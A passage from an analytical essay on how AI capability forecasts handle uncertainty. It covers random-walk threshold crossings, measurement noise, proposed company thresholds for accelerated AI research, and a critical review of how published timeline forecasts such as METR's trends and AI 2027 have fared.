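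Thresholds can also move. For example, the hacking skill needed to break into a network rises as its defences improve. If the threshold rises by c doublings a year, the gap closes at a rate of μ − c, which replaces μ in the same formulas. A threshold that rises by one doubling a year delays the mean crossing from 14.5 to 22.6 months and nearly doubles the standard deviation, to 9.1 months. If the threshold instead falls by one doubling a year, perhaps because better software tools let weaker systems do the job, the mean drops to 10.7 months and the standard deviation to 3.0.

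This makes zero and negative drift more realistic than they first appear. AI capability is unlikely to decline for years on end, but defences could improve as fast as attackers. If defences improved by 3 doublings a year and attackers by 2.8, there would still be a 26% chance that a run of positive shocks carried the attackers over the threshold at some point.

There is rarely an exact formula for the crossing time when the threshold follows a curve. *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) divides the curve into nearly straight pieces, solves each piece and joins the results. Its application is to psychological experiments in which people need less evidence to decide as time runs out. Simulation is the usual alternative, but according to *First-passage time for PDifMPs* (Desmettre, Khurana and Meddah, 2025), it tends to give crossing times that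 are too late unless the time steps are very fine. For example, a simulation with quarterly steps misses every path that crosses in February and is back below the threshold at the end of March.

### Which uncertainty matters most

Reliability engineers have the same problem when they predict how long a worn machine will last. Chen and Li (2026), in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis*, describe a reading as an uncertain starting level, plus an uncertain drift times t, plus accumulated shocks, plus an error in the reading itself. In the notation used here, the variance of a reading at time t is

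s₀² + s_μ²·t² + σ²t + r²

where s₀ is the uncertainty in the start, s_μ that in the drift, and r the measurement noise. They tested their method on simulated data for aircraft engines. An engineer who has watched many engines wear out can measure how much the starts and drifts vary from one to the next. AI progress has happened only once, so a forecaster has to infer s₀ and s_μ from the errors of a single record.

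Dividing each uncertainty in level by the drift gives a rough uncertainty in time. The next table does this for four thresholds above 16 hours. It uses a volatility of 1, a drift error of 0.58, the error in the starting level implied by METR's interval for Mythos Preview, and a threshold known to within one doubling. All entries except the mean are standard deviations in months.

| Threshold | Distance (doublings) | Mean wait (months) | Process noise | Drift | Starting level | Threshold level |
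|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| One working month | 3.4 | 14.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 working years | 10 | 43 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 8,400 working years | 20 | 86 | 11.5 | 17.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

For the nearest threshold, uncertainty about current capability and the exact threshold level matters more than future shocks, so more careful measurement would improve the forecast more than a better model of progress. This uncertainty stays constant as the distance to the threshold grows. Process noise and drift error grow as they do in a forecast of the level, so the two are equal when the mean wait is as long as the data record, which here is three years, or 8.4 doublings. A different volatility would not change that point, because the same shocks cause both errors.

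The table assumes a straight trend, so it doesn't show that other fitted curves give dates months or years apart. For the two distant thresholds, these differences could easily be the largest source of error.

### True and recorded crossings

Nobody observes capability directly. Lee and Whitmore call such a process latent and say this kind is by far the most common in practice. An analyst records a crossing when a released system first scores above the threshold, which can happen before or after the true crossing.

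Developers release systems at intervals, so the first released system above a threshold arrives some time after capability crosses it. If capability rises steadily and developers release a system every quarter, the crossing falls at a random point between two releases, and the average delay is 1.5 months. Shocks with a volatility of 1 lengthen this to 2.2 months, because capability sometimes falls back below the threshold before the next release. If a company also holds each system for three months before releasing it, the delay grows by three months.

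Measurement noise usually has the opposite effect. Any reading taken shortly before the true crossing may be high enough to exceed the threshold, and one such reading is enough to record the crossing early. The table gives the average result when capability rises steadily by 2.8 doublings a year and measurement errors are independent.

| Readings | No error | Error of half a doubling | Error of one doubling |
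|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 1.5 months late | 1.2 months late | on time |
| Every month | 0.5 months late | 0.6 months early | 3.1 months early |

Frequent releases make a threshold appear to be crossed earlier, even if progress is no faster. An analyst can reduce this effect by waiting for a second system to confirm the crossing, or by using the Kalman filter's estimate instead of the raw score.

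Errors common to all systems do not average out in this way. METR says that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the tasks make every system's horizon look twice its true length, the recorded crossing comes 4.3 months early, however many systems an analyst tests. The tasks can also be too short to record a crossing reliably. METR's 1.1 set had no tasks over 30 hours, so an analyst could have estimated a one-month horizon from it only by extrapolating.

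Another kind of error builds up over time. For example, developers might train systems more and more narrowly for the kinds of task in a test, so that scores gradually diverge from real ability. Burnashev and Tchamkerten (2010), in *Tracking a Random Walk First-Passage Time Through Noisy Observations*, study this case, assuming that the observer knows the drift and sees the random walk only through noise that accumulates like the walk's own shocks. If the noise is as large as those shocks, their formula for distant thresholds gives an average error of 4.6 months in dating a crossing ten doublings away, compared with 6.5 months for an observer who ignored the data and named the trend-line date. Later readings hardly help, because for distant thresholds even an observer with the complete record does no better. Without drift, the average error is infinite for every method.

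### Thresholds on the speed of progress

AI companies also set thresholds on how fast capability rises. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a rate of progress twice what it would expect without significant help from AI. OpenAI's is an improvement the size of a model generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, repeated for several months. Google DeepMind's is met if AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

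*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed one rule to cover all three, under which the threshold is crossed when a model causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The paper connects the first two definitions by counting extra progress. Twice the normal speed for a year yields one extra year of progress. Five times the normal speed for three months also yields one extra year, because 15 months of progress happen in three.

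The rule compares a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

speed = (new score − earlier score) / (years between the releases)

The earlier model is the company's most recent record-setting model released at least three months before. The rule triggers if the speed is at least five times a fixed baseline. Anterola and colleagues want the baseline to stay fixed because a steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising the baseline it is compared with.

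The rule was applied to Claude Mythos Preview using ECI scores that Anthropic calculates from its own selection of benchmarks. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29. The rule therefore did not trigger.

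Anterola and colleagues do not calculate how often chance alone would trigger their rule, but the random walk can be used to estimate it. At the baseline rate, a company gains 4.1 points in three months. To trigger the rule it must gain 20.5, so shocks and errors have to supply the other 16.4. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling, a volatility of 1 means 5 points per square root of a year, or 2.5 points over a quarter, so 16.4 points is 6.5 standard deviations. An error of one point in each of the two scores raises the standard deviation to 2.9 points. The table compares this rule with one that looks for twice the baseline over a year, and each entry is the chance of a false alarm in one comparison.

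| Rule | Volatility 1, process noise only | Volatility 1, with measurement noise | Volatility 2.2, process noise only | Volatility 2.2, with measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times trend for three months | 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 680 | 1 in 500 |
| Twice trend for a year | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 14 |

Both rules require the same 16.4 extra points, but the shorter rule is much harder to trigger by luck. Over a year, shocks accumulate for four times as long, so their total is typically twice as large.

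The smallest of these chances are unreliable because they assume that the volatility is known and that shocks follow a bell curve far into its tail. If a forecaster estimates the volatility from only six changes, the chance of a gain of 6.5 estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 1,600 under the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution. Breakthroughs like the one that produced reasoning models could also cause large jumps more often than under Brownian motion.

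Repeated use also raises the risk of a false alarm. If three companies were each checked against the five-times rule every quarter, a 1 in 500 chance per comparison would produce a false alarm about once in 40 years.

The three-month minimum protects the rule from measurement noise. Without it, two models released two weeks apart would need to differ by only 3.1 points to trigger the rule, and at a volatility of 1 this would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Anterola and colleagues also considered METR's time horizon as the measure but found it close to its limit. With errors of a full doubling in each reading and a baseline of 2.8 doublings a year, a rule based on time horizons would give a false alarm in about one comparison in 32.

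Keeping false alarms this rare means that the rule misses many real accelerations. If progress runs at five times the trend for three months, the measured speed is as likely to be below the threshold as above it, so the rule detects the acceleration only half the time. At a volatility of 1, progress has to be 5.9 times as fast as the trend for a 90% chance of detection. A company whose rate of progress doubled and stayed there for years, which is what Anthropic's own definition describes, would almost never trigger the rule. Anterola and colleagues present the rule as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, and any company could set a stricter one.

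A result below the threshold can still be unusual. At a volatility of 1, with measurement noise, a company progressing at the baseline rate would match the jump from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in about one comparison in 700. At a volatility of 2.2, the rate would be one in 14. The jump is therefore strong evidence of faster progress only if the volatility is low. The rule also cannot show whether AI caused any speedup. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing power changed at the same time, but they argue that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause.

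Companies control the time between releases, which is one of the two quantities in the formula. If a model released three months after its predecessor would just trigger the rule, at 5 times the baseline speed, delaying its release by a month lowers the measured speed to 3.75 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, which they suggest outside auditors may have to establish. The rule also measures past progress, since the work that produced a new model was finished before that model could speed up any research.

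## How published AI forecasts treat uncertainty, and how they have fared

In the best-known forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, each simulated run randomly draws the constants of a curve once, then follows that curve to a threshold. The runs contain no random walk, so progress within each one is smooth and doesn't vary by chance from year to year.

### One draw per run or a shock at every step

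Suppose two forecasters both give next year's time horizon a standard deviation of one doubling. The first is unsure of the drift, so she draws one value for each simulation run and keeps it throughout. The second knows the drift and adds a random shock at every step. The first forecaster's standard deviation grows in proportion to time and reaches four doublings after four years, while the second's grows with the square root of time and reaches two.

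The two forecasters also respond differently to new data. Suppose the horizon rises by one doubling more than expected in the first year. The first forecaster concludes that the drift is one doubling a year higher, and raises her four-year forecast by four doublings. The second treats the surprise as a one-time gain and raises his by one. When both kinds of uncertainty are present, the correct revision is in between. It is 1.8 doublings if the volatility is 1 and the drift has a standard error of 0.58 doublings a year, as three years of data would give. A forecaster whose model has no shocks will tend to overreact to a fast year, because the model can explain it only by a faster drift.

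### Extending a measured trend

Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI systems would have a one-month horizon on software tasks. They considered error from the choice of tasks, test runs and AI systems, from the human times, and from statistical settings such as how to weight similar tasks. For each source, they altered their data 10,000 times, refitted the trend line and extended it. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide that starts in mid-2028. They give its end as mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2030 in the discussion.

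Each altered data set gives one slope, which stays fixed until the horizon reaches a month, so the range reflects parameter uncertainty but no shocks after 2025. With a drift of 1.8 doublings a year and a volatility of 1, shocks alone would produce an 80% range of almost three years. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, neither of which the range includes. They also tried the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven systems.

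Ho and colleagues extended the trend line on their capability scale, which rises by 0.55 units a year. They forecast a score of about 4.4 in October 2028 and converted it to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Uncertainty in the slope alone accounts for both ends of that range. The slope's interval runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, and three years of growth at those two rates from GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 2.6 and 30 weeks under their conversion formula, with a week counted as 168 hours. Growth of 0.55 units a year gives about 8 weeks, so the central figure of 17 looks too high.

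The range therefore doesn't account for shocks, error in GPT-5's score, or error in the conversion. If volatility were one doubling per square root of a year, a 95% range around 8 weeks would run from about four days to two years.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the supporting *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

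Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success until it reaches the task length such a coder would need. Most of the inputs follow log-normal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
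| Horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The simulation also picks the shape of the growth curve at random. In Lifland's version, growth is exponential in 45% of runs. In another 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the remaining 10% of runs, each takes 10% longer. The simulation then shortens the forecast time to account for AI speeding up research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

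Leaving out shocks makes little difference here because the inputs are so uncertain. In Lifland's exponential runs, before any speed-up from AI, uncertainty about the doubling time alone gives the forecast date a standard deviation of about 37 months, and uncertainty about the requirement alone gives it about 24. Adding shocks with a volatility of 1 would raise the combined standard deviation from 44 months to 45. Shocks do matter for a narrow range like Kwa and colleagues'.

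The shape of the curve matters far more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Raising the required horizon from 10 years to 1,200 years then delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by only four months, compared with 31 months on the exponential curve.

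Lifland and Jurkovic's second method is closer to a model in which improvements arrive at random times. It starts when AI systems reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds up the waits for seven further advances, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland's median waits add up to 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. If the waits were independent, long and short ones would partly offset each other, but the simulation correlates them positively, so a run with one long wait tends to have others. This made the 80% range wider, from 2025 to beyond 2050.

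### Two objections to the 2025 model

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote the most detailed critique. He objected that the simulation starts from exactly 15 minutes even though METR's measurement has wide error bars, and that there was no reason to prefer the chosen accelerating curve over many others. He also said that Lifland and Jurkovic had barely tested the model against data and that their description of it did not match parts of the code.

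The objection to the fixed start is the least important. If the starting value were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by one doubling, or 4.5 months. The objection to the curve is much stronger, because the choice of curve largely determines the date. Lifland read the critique before publication, accepted some points and promised changes, but still disagreed about method. He and Jurkovic later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They consider this unavoidable because the evidence is too limited to extrapolate conclusively.

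They had already revised the model in May 2025, a month after publication. Lifland's median moved from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. In December they also reported a coding error. If AI sped up research 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the speed-up halfway should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. This had made the median about nine months too early, and the sampled ranges did not allow for bugs.

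Another reader objected that the log-normal distributions put too much probability on very short doubling times, and therefore on very early dates. He argued that an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance would not. Lifland replied, correctly, that for the main doubling time the two curves looked almost the same. The chance of a doubling time under two months is 4.2% with the log-normal and 4.1% with the inverse Gaussian.

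The critic then limited his objection to a second doubling time, which the model uses after AI systems reach the top of RE-Bench. Its 80% range runs from half a month to 18 months. The log-normal gives more weight to extremely short values than the matching inverse Gaussian does, but only to values below about 11 days. The inverse Gaussian has a median of 2.1 months instead of 3.0, so switching to it would make the typical forecast earlier. Changing the distribution doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is the width of the range.

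The argument also confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a random walk takes to climb a fixed distance, so it would suit a model in which each doubling takes a random time. Lifland and Jurkovic's log-normal instead describes their uncertainty about the doubling time, which each simulation then treats as known.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how researchers, computing power and AI labour improve AI software. The model draws new parameter values for each run and takes the future supply of human researchers and computers as given. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

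Lifland adjusted the simulated dates to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He made the median a year and a half later and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The adjustment is a guess, because sampling a model's parameters can't measure the error that comes from the model itself being wrong.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa criticised the model for depending too heavily on one of its 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he points out that changing this parameter can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. One of the modellers replied that the parameter could move the date even further, because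 it also allows growth to slow, and that plain exponential growth gave 2035 with his own settings.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. The share f of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute (computing power times software efficiency) grows. Research output depends on human labour divided by 1 − f, because people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. Kwa draws the parameters once per run from triangular distributions, which peak at a best guess and fall linearly to zero on either side. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power follow fixed schedules.

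In the median run of Kwa's model, AI does 99% of the work in 2032. Most of the spread between runs comes from how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much effective compute further automation requires. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise AI's share of the work from 50% to 73%. At his starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years if automation did not speed up that growth.

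The AI Futures Project has updated its forecast dates three times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, after three months of new data. Both had adopted shorter doubling times. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier.

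In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of Kwa's point. They called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, partly because people disagree strongly about whether the trend accelerates, and added two other methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But he regarded 1.04 as a rough lower bound for current uplift, and starting from that value would take 44 months. With this method, the main dispute is about current uplift, which researchers can at least measure, rather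 than the shape of the trend.

In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update relies on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. At the low end of METR's range, a factor of 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by less than a third. A single estimate this uncertain is weak evidence for so large a revision.

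A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast. The group replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen if progress looked slower, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. Forecasts usually skew towards late dates in this way when the drift is uncertain.

### A forecast with no range

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, let the drift change over time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves with the computing power companies use for experiments. If computing power and the horizon have both grown at steady rates, those rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the drift. If human researchers also improve efficiency and their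 numbers keep growing, the same slowdown would cut the drift by about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025 and applied it to the company's spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. They project that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the period of slower growth.

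This forecast has no random elements. It fixes the ratio, the spending path and the form of the equations, and gives dates without a range. This leaves out considerable uncertainty, since the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven in a variant where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The model also rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because it assumes AI researchers play no role in improving algorithms.

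Growth in computing power would be the natural input to make random. A forecaster who gave a slowdown in that growth a 50% chance would get a distribution with two peaks, around 2029 and 2033. The median would fall between them, in a period when few simulated paths cross the capability threshold.

### The record so far

An early set of forecasts underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would achieve by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best score was 67.5%.

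Ho and colleagues' backtest from September 2024 did better, predicting only slightly less progress than occurred over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just as reasoning models appeared, and every system that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. However, they used only one starting date, so the backtest is only one test of their method.

Later forecasts can be roughly scored against METR's November 2026 horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. The first two rows of the table extrapolate from o3's 110-minute horizon, using doubling times that Kwa and colleagues estimated. The third converts a projection by Ho and colleagues, and the last two give Cotra's own judgements about the end of 2026.

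| Forecast | Starting point | Central value | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, doubling every 207 days | April 2025 | 13 hours | 10 to 21 hours (95%) |
| Trend of 2024 systems, doubling every 143 days | April 2025 | 30 hours | none |
| Capability scale, 0.55 units a year | October 2025 | 27 hours | 18 to 44 hours (95%) |
| Judgement for the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (60%) |
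| Revised judgement for the end of 2026 | March 2026 | over 100 hours | none |

The long-run trend gave the least accurate forecast, although METR's newer tasks may account for some of its error. The faster trend, in which Kwa and colleagues had little confidence, was off by less than half a doubling.

Cotra made her first forecast on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, halfway to that median in doublings. By March she thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100, which her January forecast had given about a 1 in 100 chance. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of the year, above her original 80th percentile but only half of her revised guess. She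 had treated a very noisy measurement as evidence about the drift, as a forecaster would if their model had no random shocks.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also overestimated progress and later underestimated it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. When METR first measured GPT-5 that month, its horizon was a little over two hours. In his 2026 update, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but several systems in a row had beaten his expectations. He almost doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. He had also expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be four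 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimated that they were 20 times as long.

The scores for *AI 2027* have also shifted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The February figure depends on how they averaged, since taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters did this grading themselves, and the scenario's pace has no error bars to test.

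Time horizons alone can't yet settle the dispute between titotal and Lifland about acceleration. Early in 2026, titotal observed that METR's plain exponential had held up for almost a year, while the accelerating curve had not. With the median inputs and no speed-up from AI, the 2025 model's exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 5 hours for November 2026, and its accelerating curve gives 12 hours. If the 80% horizon is still a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, the actual 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, which is between the two curves.

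### Narrow ranges, a wrong drift or a new regime

How serious a forecast miss looks can depend heavily on the error model, as Kwa and colleagues' trend shows. The November reading is 1.6 doublings above their long-run trend extended from o3. That is an error of six standard deviations if the only uncertainty counted is their interval for the slope. Adding shocks with a volatility of 1 reduces it to 1.3 standard deviations, and an overshoot that large should happen about one time in ten. The slope-only interval was too narrow, whether or not the forecast had other faults.

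The drift was probably too low as well. A single upward shock would leave a constant gap between the readings and the old trend, while a higher drift would make the gap grow. If the old trend starts from o3's horizon of 119 minutes on METR's revised task set, GPT-5 (214 minutes on the same set) was 0.3 doublings above it in August 2025, Opus 4.6 was 1.2 above in February 2026, and the November reading was 1.5 above. This growing gap suggests a higher drift, although errors of half a doubling or more in each reading and the change of tasks weaken the evidence.

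Whether to call this a wrong estimate or a new regime depends on when the drift changed. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the growth rate on their capability scale and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If that date is right, the faster growth had already lasted a year when METR published the 207-day trend, and the mistake was to average over both periods. But the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The April date also falls several months before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the change.

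The forecasts missed in both directions. The trend lines and Cotra's January forecast were too low, while Greenblatt's possible eight-hour horizon and Cotra's revision were too high. A volatile process could produce that pattern, especially if forecasters keep adjusting to the latest reading, but a general bias towards caution would not.

There are too few tests to say how wide a good range should be. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of resolved forecasts and of independent checks on influential models among the field's main weaknesses. Every row of the table above is scored against the same METR measurement, so if that measurement is twice the true value, every score would change.

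Suppose one forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only half the time. The second forecaster is five times as likely to miss on any one forecast, but the first is only 1.8 times as likely to hit. Five independent hits in a row would favour the first by about 19 to 1, and with yearly forecasts of the same series, collecting them would take at least five years.

Models of automated AI research are even harder to test. Kwa wanted to backtest his model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so if companies or governments do, the outcome will not show whether the dates were right.
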